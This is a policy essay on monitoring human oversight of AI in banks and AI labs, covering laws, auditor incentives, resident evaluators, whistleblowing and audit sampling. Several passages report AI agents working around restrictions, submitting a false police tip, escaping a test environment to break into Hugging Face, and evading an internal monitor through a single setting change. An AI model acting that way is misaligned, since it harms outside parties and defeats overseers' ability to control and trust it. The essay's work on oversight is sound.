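SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not help much in monitoring a bank's use of AI, because they apply to developers of the most powerful models. A bank that buys a coding agent and lets it rewrite the lending software has no duty under either law to report how it reviews the agent's work.

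### What changes between assessments

The second gap is that companies assess a system at one point in time and then keep changing it. Products have release dates and version numbers, partly because customers dislike surprises, but an internal system can get new training data or tools from one day to the next, or split into several variants. Sixty small changes that each make it 1% more capable would together make it about 82% more capable, even if no single change looked important. Human review that was adequate for the original system may also no longer be enough. For example, an engineer who could follow twenty actions an hour may not be able to follow two hundred an hour two months later.

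The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act, requires a new assessment when capabilities change materially. The American state laws combine regular reports with criteria that each company writes for itself. In both cases the company decides whether a change is big enough to matter. A company could easily let dozens of changes through one at a time, either in good faith or deliberately.

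### What regulators learn, and from whom

The third gap is that regulators know little beyond what companies tell them. The table lists the main disclosure duties relevant to internal use.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
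| **Regular disclosure** | Public framework that covers internal risks; confidential quarterly risk summaries | The same, plus registration every two years | General safety framework; detailed report when a model is placed on the market |
| **Incidents** | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Serious incidents at any stage of a model's life, even before release |

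The quarterly summaries are the most direct source of information about internal use. They cover catastrophic risk, which California defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A developer can propose a reasonable schedule other than quarterly to the state. Regulators receive a summary without the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper found nothing in either state law that lets regulators verify its accuracy. New York's register will identify the developers but not the systems they run internally.

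European regulators may get less detail about purely internal models. Kwon and Casper say regulators mainly see the general framework for these models, because the detailed report is due only when a model goes on the market. But Kwon and Casper also read the Act's Recital 97 as treating a model as "placed on the market" once its developer builds it into a system for its own use. On that reading, the detailed report might be due, and a regulator or court will have to settle the question.

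Nobody outside the company routinely checks whether its list of internal systems is complete, whether it was right to call a change immaterial, or whether its reviewers read what they approved. The duties in the table don't require the company to report on that last point, so it could send every report on time even if its engineers approved code in two seconds.

Regulators with stronger powers might still not know which companies to use them on. A federal bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025 would let the government demand code, training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But Kwon and Casper warn that a company could breach the bill by running a powerful internal system, and go undetected for years unless an employee spoke up or the company released the system.

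### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Sometimes the company doesn't know what its AI has done either. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on other real websites. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

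The case is an exception to Kwon and Casper's claim that internal systems send no signals to the outside world, but the signal was of little use. The tip ended up as spam, and a police officer reading it would have had no obvious reason to suspect an AI company.

A company can miss a single action by its AI agents because they take so many. If the agents take a million actions a day, checking each for ten seconds would take about 463 people working six hours each. The company therefore has to rely on software or check only a sample. If it checks a random one in a hundred actions, it has a 99% chance of missing any particular one.

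Disclosure laws can't make up for this. California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that took two months to notice one could still report it on time. The false tip probably wouldn't have counted as a critical safety incident anyway, because the term covers only much graver events, such as a loss of control that causes injury or death. A duty to report what the firm discovers also gives it a reason not to look very hard. A firm that searches its records thoroughly will have more to report than a careless competitor, and an outsider who compares their reports could mistake the careless firm for the safer one.

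### What Google DeepMind's 88% counts

In October 2026 Google DeepMind published a measure of how much its own AI development still depended on people: about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, October 2026). According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), AI had not significantly accelerated research and development from end to end, and humans remained involved even though AI was automating some components.

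The 88% figure covers changes that engineers steered, so it gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for the rate of meaningful human review. An engineer who types "fix the failing test" and never looks at the result has arguably steered the change, but their review was at best nominal. The other 12% of changes may have had a careful review at the end, since Google says its developers review AI-generated code.

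The share of changes with human involvement also depends on what Google counts as one change. Suppose people helped with 880 of 1,000 changes. If engineers split each of those 880 into two smaller changes, the share rises from 88% to 94% (1,760 of 1,880) without any more checking. A corrected spelling mistake also counts as much as a change to the software that restricts what agents may do, so the share would greatly understate the importance of any such software changes among the 12% made without human involvement.

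To check the figure, an outsider would need Google's definition of steering and contributing, with examples of borderline cases. They would also need a complete list of changes, checked against the code repository for omissions, and a decision on whether to include experimental code. They could then choose changes at random and read the instructions, edits and review records for each. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the 88% to within about three percentage points, so getting access would be harder than the sampling. Even with access, the outsider would learn only that a person took part in each change. To find out whether that person was needed, someone would have to give agents similar tasks without human help and compare the results.

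In an interview in late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This needn't contradict the October report, because AI could help with many parts of the work without speeding up the whole, or the situation could have changed in a few weeks. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

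Other measures have similar limits. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how much the company's staff use agents, how researchers spend their time, how many lines of code change and how many experiments they run. These measures help track automation, but any of them could rise whether review is good or bad. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes also tracking incidents in which AI systems subvert control, to help find out whether oversight is keeping pace. That would be closer to what a monitor needs, although the Philadelphia case suggests that a firm's count of its own incidents could be incomplete.

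### The firms' case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep much of their internal AI use confidential. Their methods for building and testing models are valuable trade secrets, and information they give a government can leak or become public under transparency laws. An internal model may also be more capable than anything the company has released, and foreign governments may want to steal it. A description of the model's safeguards and permissions would help anyone trying to do so. Records of what agents did can also contain customers' data and employees' messages, and logging how long each engineer spent on each review is a form of employee surveillance.

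Secrecy limited what outsiders could check when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could accelerate other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, especially for anyone who fears a race between developers. But METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts can't propose other interpretations without seeing it.

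These arguments are stronger against publication than against confidential inspection. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear regulators have inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data, and that drug companies submit trial protocols and results before their products reach the market. They also doubt that secrecy keeps internal models safe, because strong security is expensive and slows companies down when competition rewards speed.

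An inspector checking only human oversight could avoid seeing some of the firm's most valuable secrets. Counts of changes, reviewers and minutes spent on review reveal little about how to train a model, and the inspector could read them on the firm's premises. With these counts, the inspector could spot a reviewer who approves a thousand changes a day, but would have to read the code to judge whether a particular change got enough time.

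## Who could do the monitoring

Eight kinds of monitor could check whether a firm keeps human review meaningful. Who employs a monitor may matter as much as the review records it reads. The table compares what each kind can see, how well it understands what it sees, who pays for it, and what it loses by not reporting a lapse.

| Monitor | What it can see | Understanding | Who pays | Cost of silence |
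|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm's own safety team** | Most of the firm's systems and records | High | The firm | Low; speaking up may cost more |
| **Hired auditor** | Whatever the contract covers | Good on procedures, mixed on AI | Usually the firm | Reputation, if anyone finds out |
| **Government inspector** | Whatever the law opens | Often behind the firm's | Taxpayers or a levy | Blame after a disaster |
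| **Evaluator stationed inside the firm** | Daily work, systems, conversations | High | The firm, donors or the state | Reputation, if anyone finds out |
| **Rival firm** | Prices, speed, what new recruits say | High | Itself | Customers lost to a cheaper competitor |
| **Employee who reports** | Their own desk and their colleagues' | High for their own work | The firm | Mostly a bad conscience |
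| **People affected by decisions** | Their own result | Low | Nobody | They keep bearing the harm |
| **AI monitor** | Everything the firm records and connects to it | Uneven | Whoever runs it, usually the firm | None |

Most monitors who can observe an AI company well depend on it for their income, and most financially independent monitors see very little. A legislature can change who pays a monitor, or the consequences of staying silent, fairly quickly, but teaching an inspector how an AI company works takes longer.

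Under Ostrom's fourth principle, as Stern adapted it for harm that falls on outsiders, monitors should also answer to the people affected. Whether they do depends on who can dismiss or punish a monitor who keeps quiet. Refused applicants can't dismiss the bank's auditor. Government inspectors answer to them indirectly, through elections. A safety team, a hired auditor and an AI monitor that the bank runs all answer to the bank.

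### A fourfold fine for silence

On 13 June 1704 the users of Raalterwoold, a Dutch common, set a higher fine for failing to report an offence than for committing it. They banned everyone from grazing sheep or cutting sods in a marked-out part of their marshland, with a fine of 2 goudgulden per offence. Sworn members of the common had to report offenders and owed four times the fine if they did not. *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021), a study of European commons, reproduces the rule and reports other clauses that punished people who knew of an offence and kept quiet.

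A bribe is hard to arrange because the official's penalty is four times the offender's. An offender would pay at most 2 goudgulden for an official's silence, since that is all it saves, while the official risks 8. If the chance of exposure is above one in four, the official expects to lose more than any offender would sensibly offer. That chance seems achievable on an open marsh, where sheep are easy to see.

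The same multiple would have little effect at the bank. Suppose an auditor earns $200,000 a year from the bank and expects to keep the contract for five years if the reports are favourable. Silence is worth about $1 million to the auditor. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $10 million to outweigh that gain. The prospect of keeping the contract has the same effect as a bribe, so the bank doesn't need to offer one.

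Penalizing monitors for not reporting lapses can also lead them to report every doubtful file, and some of those reports will lead to false findings. A monitor who checks one file in a hundred will also miss most lapses through no fault of their own. The penalty should therefore apply only to monitors who concealed a lapse or missed one that a competent check of the same files would have found.

### Safety teams and employees who speak up

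A firm's own safety team can usually find a lapse sooner and more cheaply than anyone else, because it knows which systems the firm runs and can ask the engineers directly. But managers set its budget, decide which launches it reviews and can ignore what it finds. The team is therefore much less useful when managers would rather not know about lapses.

Individual employees are in a similar position, except that finding lapses isn't their job and reporting one outside the firm could end their career. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting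 to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. Outsiders have almost no way to tell who is right, but other employees will have noticed the case either way.

American law generally protects people who report violations of the law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that this protection leaves out many AI risks, because the conduct that worries employees is often legal. Whether the law protects an employee who reports that human review is done in name only therefore depends largely on whether some law required the review. An engineer whose company only promised customers that people check its AI's code may have little protection, unless the promise itself was unlawful.

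California's SB 53 goes further for developers of the most powerful models. It bars them from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this narrower coverage to late amendments. A software engineer who sees a colleague approve a thousand changes without reading them might not be covered, and the bank's loan officer would not be, because the bank doesn't develop such models.

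The officer would have better legal protection in the European Union. The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of data protection law, which a bank may commit if it passes off automated refusals as human decisions. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act. In August 2026, the US Congress was still considering proposals to protect whistleblowers who work in AI.

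Stronger protection could make a large difference where only a few people know about a lapse. If five employees know, for example, and each one's chance of telling an outsider rises from 5% to 20%, the chance that at least one of them does rises from about 23% to 67%, again assuming that they decide independently. Protection against dismissal may not be enough to produce that increase, since it does little to prevent a stalled career or a reputation for disloyalty. Employees can also be wrong or have a grievance, so a report is a reason to open the files but not proof of a lapse.

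### Who pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

An auditor can gather that proof, but the firm usually chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required certain polluting plants to commission an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported to the state regulator.

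*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested an alternative at 473 plants. The researchers randomly placed about half the plants in a new system, while the rest went on choosing and paying their own auditors. In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the auditor received a fixed fee from a common pool regardless of what they reported. Independent engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random selection of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

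Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (the dust and soot in the smoke), when 59% actually did. Reported readings bunched just below the legal limit, which suggests that many auditors wrote down a convenient number rather than measuring badly. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. The cuts came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

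Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, where the plant had no say over the fee and an engineer might come to check. So the explanation can't just be that the old system attracted dishonest people.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Random assignment without re-checks might leave auditors honest but lazy, and re-checks might achieve little if plants could still drop an honest auditor. A second engineer can also check a chimney reading by measuring it again. The quality of a loan officer's attention is harder to re-measure, although planted test cases allow something close to this because their author knows the right answer. A banking version could charge every bank a levy, assign auditors at random, and have a second team repeat some of the tests.

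Governments are mostly not building this version. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. Illinois already has a law, SB 315, that requires large AI developers to have a third party audit their compliance each year. The developer hires the auditor, as companies did in Gujarat's old system.

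### Paying for what monitors find

Governments could instead pay monitors for each lapse they find. Some villages Ostrom studied did roughly this by letting guards keep part of the fines. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models the idea for a market in which AI companies must buy oversight from private regulators. Companies and regulators in the model gradually copy the strategies with the highest payoffs.

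Rewards for finding unsafe conduct turned out to work badly, because firms adjust to how closely regulators look. Suppose an inspection costs $1,000 and finding a lapse earns $10,000. Inspecting is profitable only if more than one inspection in ten finds a lapse. If thorough inspections lead most firms to comply, inspectors earn fewer rewards and stop investing in better methods, and firms can start cutting review again.

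Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government discovers that they missed unsafe conduct they should have caught. Regulators would therefore still be paid when there is no unsafe conduct to find. Like the Raalterwoold rule and the Gujarat re-checks, the proposal penalizes monitors for failing to report and needs somebody to check them. The evidence for it is theoretical, and a government that rarely detects missed lapses would end up paying regulators for doing very little.

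### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the accord's four layers as technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is "morally binding", which means it is voluntary. Basu (2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

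The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord has no penalties, so a company that missed every date would face embarrassment and perhaps worse relations with the White House.

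The accord also has little directly to do with human review. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Keeping people in charge of what agents do is one way to achieve this, but an auditor could complete the audit without learning whether anyone reads what they approve.

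Some of the sharpest criticism of the audit terms comes from auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord leaves open who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality, and a firm that helped design a company's controls could also approve them. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter entry rules. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also asks for rules in his Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), partly so that careless competitors can't undercut auditors who do the work properly.

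The undercutting they describe is a real risk when clients can shop for a lenient auditor, but their commercial interest may help explain which remedies they favour. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality review. These would all help, especially the last, but each company would still choose and pay its own auditor. Gujarat's auditors already needed the regulator's approval, and most of the violations still went unreported. Assigning auditors at random would go further, but audit firms would lose the client relationships they depend on.

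The accord provides for three checks: an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee. They are less separate than they look, because the company chooses the first two and supplies much of the information that all three will use. If the company leaves an internal system off its list, all three could miss it.

### Evaluators with a desk inside the firm

Resident evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the company he runs, to hosting them. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and assess how it trains its models. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included resident evaluators as one of five principles for federal legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI systems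 improving themselves, and a slower pace of development.

Resident monitors can find things that a visitor reading documents would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outside testers have often received only the finished model, shortly before release. By then the company may have used it internally for months, and the test reveals little about the procedures around it. Apollo wants to do this work itself, but the point is hard to dispute, since someone who tests only a loan-scoring model will learn nothing about the officer.

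Two short trials in 2026 give some idea of what access can achieve. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a METR employee spent three weeks in March attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The employee found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that the activity would probably escape monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

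The second trial followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's internal agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could not question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. There were so many records that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Working on site doesn't help evaluators much if they have too little time and can't get the data they need.

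Longer arrangements are now beginning. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given six METR employees equipment and office space but can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. METR will publish its results, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

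There is also no settled system for funding independent evaluation, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges. It announces that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. The Gujarat results support that preference over Anthropic's current practice. Accenture is so large that it may not need Anthropic's fees, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

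### When residents side with the firm

A resident evaluator eats lunch with the people they evaluate, relies on them for explanations and may hope to work with them one day. These ties can affect the findings even if everyone acts honestly. After six months, the evaluator may find an engineer's reason for skipping a review more convincing than a stranger would.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has a conflict of interest before its staff even arrive at Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can end its access at will.

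The charge about social ties is serious, but few people understand these systems well enough to evaluate them, and many of those people know one another. Excluding everyone with a friend at an AI company could therefore leave evaluators who are independent but easily fooled. METR has also published unwelcome findings about its hosts, including the flaw at Anthropic. The charge about access is harder to answer. An evaluator who can stay only while the company is content has a reason to save criticism for the most important problems, and a lapse in routine human review may not seem important enough to raise.

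Bank regulation offers a partial remedy. Charnock and colleagues note that certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. For AI evaluators, they mainly discuss cooling-off periods that would stop people from taking secrets to a competitor. A rule against joining the host company would do more to stop evaluators from using the assignment to win a job there. Rotating evaluators between companies would also help, though each newcomer would need time to learn the systems.

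How findings are disclosed outside the company matters as much. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluator would disclose whether a redaction affects the conclusions. Serious concerns would go to the board, and to a government body if they remained unresolved. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before publication. These might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but they would make the published reports unreliable as evidence, because companies could withdraw whenever the findings were bad and the public would see only the good ones.

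A law could take the decision about access away from the company. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of Congress, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. If such a regulator stationed its own staff inside AI companies, a company couldn't expel an evaluator for being difficult, and the evaluator would answer, through elected politicians, to the public that bears the harm. Anthropic's draft bill relies on private evaluators instead. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), AI companies could pay these evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the results, and the evaluators would have 72 hours to report certain imminent risks to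 the Commerce Department.

That is a duty to report, as in Raalterwoold, but its threshold is much higher. It covers only foreseeable, imminent risks of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a few listed causes. An evaluator who found engineers approving code unread would probably not have to report it. A fee that doesn't depend on the results also solves less than it seems to, because the company can still decide whom to hire next year.

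Government evaluators have weaknesses too. Governments may pay too little to attract people who understand the systems, and Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Evaluators also answer to politicians with other aims. The president who signed the accord supports rapid construction of data centres, and an evaluator whose findings delayed a leading American company might get little political support.

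### Rivals and the people harmed

Rival firms have both the expertise and a motive to complain. A bank that pays for real review loses business to one that doesn't. It may suspect that a competitor is skipping review if complex applications are decided there in seconds, and it may learn more from loan officers it has recruited from that competitor. But speed can come from better software, and a rival profits from an accusation whether or not it is true. Rivals that have all cut their own review also have a reason to stay quiet, since an investigation of one bank could spread to the rest. Their complaints are therefore useful mainly for deciding where a more neutral monitor should look.

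People affected by decisions pass Ostrom's test most clearly, because they are the ones harmed, but they also see the least of how those decisions are made. A loan applicant may know that the bank's stated reason for refusal is wrong, but not whether an officer read the file. Somebody therefore has to collect complaints in one place. One complaint looks like an ordinary mistake, but three hundred that mention the same misread payslip suggest that nobody is catching that error. The people harmed by lapses could also help appoint the monitors. For example, a consumer organisation could sit on the panel that chooses which auditors are eligible for random assignment, and vote to remove one who repeatedly missed obvious lapses.

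When a company uses AI internally, the people harmed may not be its customers. OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's tests. Hugging Face is now in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. It would bring some technical knowledge and recent experience of being harmed as an outsider, a combination that refused loan applicants rarely have.

### AI monitors

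Software can check far more activity than people can. An AI monitor at the bank could compare every refusal with its file and note every approval that took two seconds. It doesn't get bored, and the prospect of a job at the bank can't influence it. Penalties can't deter it from missing lapses either, so a penalty for failing to report one has to fall on whoever runs the monitor.

If the bank runs the monitor, the bank decides what it covers, how suspicious a case must be to raise an alert, and who reads the alerts. The flaw METR found at Anthropic shows how easily coverage can fail even when a company wants the monitor to work. A bank that didn't want it to work could leave one office unconnected, or raise the threshold until the alerts stopped.

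Alerts also create more work for people. Suppose a company's agents take a million harmless actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. At ten minutes each, the 1,000 false alarms alone would occupy about 28 people working six hours a day. If the company employs three people for the job, their checks will soon become nominal, like the review the alerts were meant to protect.

An outside monitor could run its own software on the firm's records, so the firm would not control the threshold. The software would still depend on the firm to supply complete records, and it might share blind spots with the AI system it checks. People could test the software by planting lapses in the records, just as testers plant wrong refusals among a loan officer's files.

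### Which monitors to combine

*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2024) starts from the finding that human overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and proposes designing institutions that expect this. The people who monitor the overseers may also fail, so a good combination of monitors is one whose members fail for different reasons.

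Suppose only half of a bank's lapses leave a trace in its records. The safety team, a hired auditor and a board committee all work from those records, and each independently catches half of the lapses that appear there. Together they catch 87.5% of the recorded lapses, but only about 44% of all lapses. Adding a fourth monitor of the same kind raises the total to 47%. Instead adding employees who report just one in five of the unrecorded lapses, and none of the recorded ones, raises it to 54%, because they see lapses that the other monitors can't.

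Employees and assigned auditors work especially well together. An employee may know that the Friday batch goes through unread but have no safe way to prove it. If the employee tells an auditor, who might not have thought to check Fridays, the auditor can demand the files. The auditor should be drawn at random from a common pool, because an employee would be unwise to confide in someone who wants the bank's business next year.

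Complaints from applicants can direct the same auditor to errors that employees have stopped noticing. An AI monitor can search all the records for similar cases, while people investigate the ones it finds and check for any it misses. For an ordinary bank, this combination is probably better value than a resident evaluator, who would be expensive and spend most days watching routine work.

When an AI company uses its AI internally, customers and rivals see almost nothing, so employees and resident evaluators have to do more of the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues expect that staff may tell an evaluator in the building about concerns they haven't raised with management. But employees may stay silent if the law doesn't protect them, and an evaluator whom the company can expel is in a poor position to act on what they say. A government inspector with a legal right of entry could take over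 from employees and evaluators if they can reach the inspector without asking the company first.

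## What an audit of human oversight can find

Suppose an auditor from a common pool visits the bank. The bank refuses 12,000 loan applications a year on an AI system's advice, and it has promised that a loan officer reviews each refusal before the letter goes out. The auditor has to check whether the bank keeps this promise, relying mostly on records the bank made and people it employs. The work involves defining which decisions need review, getting a full list of them, drawing a sample, reconstructing each sampled review, interviewing the officers, testing whether they can overrule the system in practice, and issuing an opinion.

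### Which decisions count

Before opening any files, the auditor should settle whether "every refusal" includes applications that the software closed as incomplete and loans it offered at a rate nobody would accept. If these don't count as refusals, the bank can avoid review by relabelling cases. The auditor should also decide in advance what would show that a review was done properly. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) shows how to turn a legal requirement into criteria that an auditor can test. For the bank, the criteria might be that an officer opened the full file before the letter went out, had enough time to read it, and recorded a reason that fits the documents.

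The auditor also has to examine the whole decision, including the officer's part in it. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules of Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools, leave open whether an audit covers the tool alone, the whole decision process or only part of it. An excellent audit of the bank's scoring software could leave out the officer entirely.

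### The sample and the list

If 2% of refusals are lapses, a randomly chosen file has a 98% chance of being sound. The chance that 150 such files are all sound is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who opens 150 files and finds no lapse can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 2%. But 2% of 12,000 is 240 people a year, so there could still be many unreviewed refusals even if the sample is clean.

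An auditor needs a much larger sample to find rarer lapses. A 95% chance of finding at least one requires ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − r) files, where r is the share of refusals that are lapses.

| Share of refusals that are lapses | Files the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

An auditor who samples 150 files learns about as much about a list of 12 million refusals as about a list of 12,000, because the list's length barely matters when it is much longer than the sample.

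The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every lapse in the files they open. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding none in 150 files rises from 5% to 22%. The formula also assumes that they pick files at random. Picking whole days instead can make them much more likely to miss every lapse. Suppose all the lapses happened on five of the year's 250 working days, when the bank was short of staff. An auditor who picks five days at random and reads every file from them will read about 240 files, but has a 90% chance of missing all five bad days.

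An incomplete list does more damage than either mistake. Suppose the bank refused 14,000 people, but the list omits 2,000 who applied through a phone app whose refusals no officer sees. The auditor could read all 12,000 listed files and find nothing wrong, although one refusal in seven was a lapse.

To test whether the list is complete, the auditor needs a source outside it. The company that posts the bank's letters knows how many refusals it sent, and the auditor can pick 150 of those letters at random and look for each on the list. If 2% of refusals are missing from the list, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of the 150 will be among them.

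An AI company's internal agents don't send refusal letters, so an auditor has to find them through other records. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, suggest checking a firm's inventory of agents against the systems that issue their identities and store their passwords. Agents need credentials to do anything useful, so this should catch most accidental omissions. Many inventories don't get even this check. City & State (2026) reports that New York's city government relies on its agencies to say which AI tools they use, a practice the State Comptroller has criticised.

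### Reconstructing the reviews

For each file in the sample, the auditor builds a timeline showing when the AI made its recommendation, when the officer opened the file, which documents they looked at, what else they did in those minutes, and when the letter went out. It is a lapse if the officer opened the file only after the letter went out. A recorded reason that repeats the AI's summary word for word is suspicious but proves less, because the summary may have been right.

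The auditor can also decide each case without seeing the AI's recommendation. If they would have reversed ten of the 150 refusals and the officers reversed none, something is probably wrong, even if each of the ten is arguable.

Auditors can also report lapses that did not happen. An auditor who wrongly fails 1% of proper reviews has a 78% chance of reporting at least one lapse in 150 files at a bank that has none. A second auditor should therefore judge the doubtful files independently, and the bank should have a chance to produce missing documents before the auditor decides.

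Interviews help explain patterns in the files. The auditor should talk to officers without their managers and start from a particular case, because officers can rehearse an answer about policy more easily than an account of what they did on a particular file. It also helps to ask what happened the last time they reversed a refusal. Officers have jobs to protect, so the auditor should compare their answers with the records. For example, an officer who signed off 210 files in a day can't have spent ten minutes on each.

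The auditor tests an officer's power to overrule the software by checking what happened after real reversals. The bank may have offered the loan, the software may have refused it again overnight, or a manager may have undone the reversal. The officer may also have lost a bonus for missing a target. If the sample has no reversals, the auditor can watch an officer try to reverse a planted test case and see whether it takes a manager's password, which would mean the officer doesn't have much authority.

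The opinion should give the period, the source of the list, the number of files and the rate of lapses that the sample can rule out. It should also give the conditions under which it stops being valid, such as the bank replacing the lending model or halving the number of officers. Ghanem and Al-Bander allow AI systems to gather evidence for an audit but require the opinion to be signed by a named person who has the authority to withhold it. That person is also a human in the loop, and a busy audit partner can sign without reading, just as a loan officer can.

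### How much access the auditor needs

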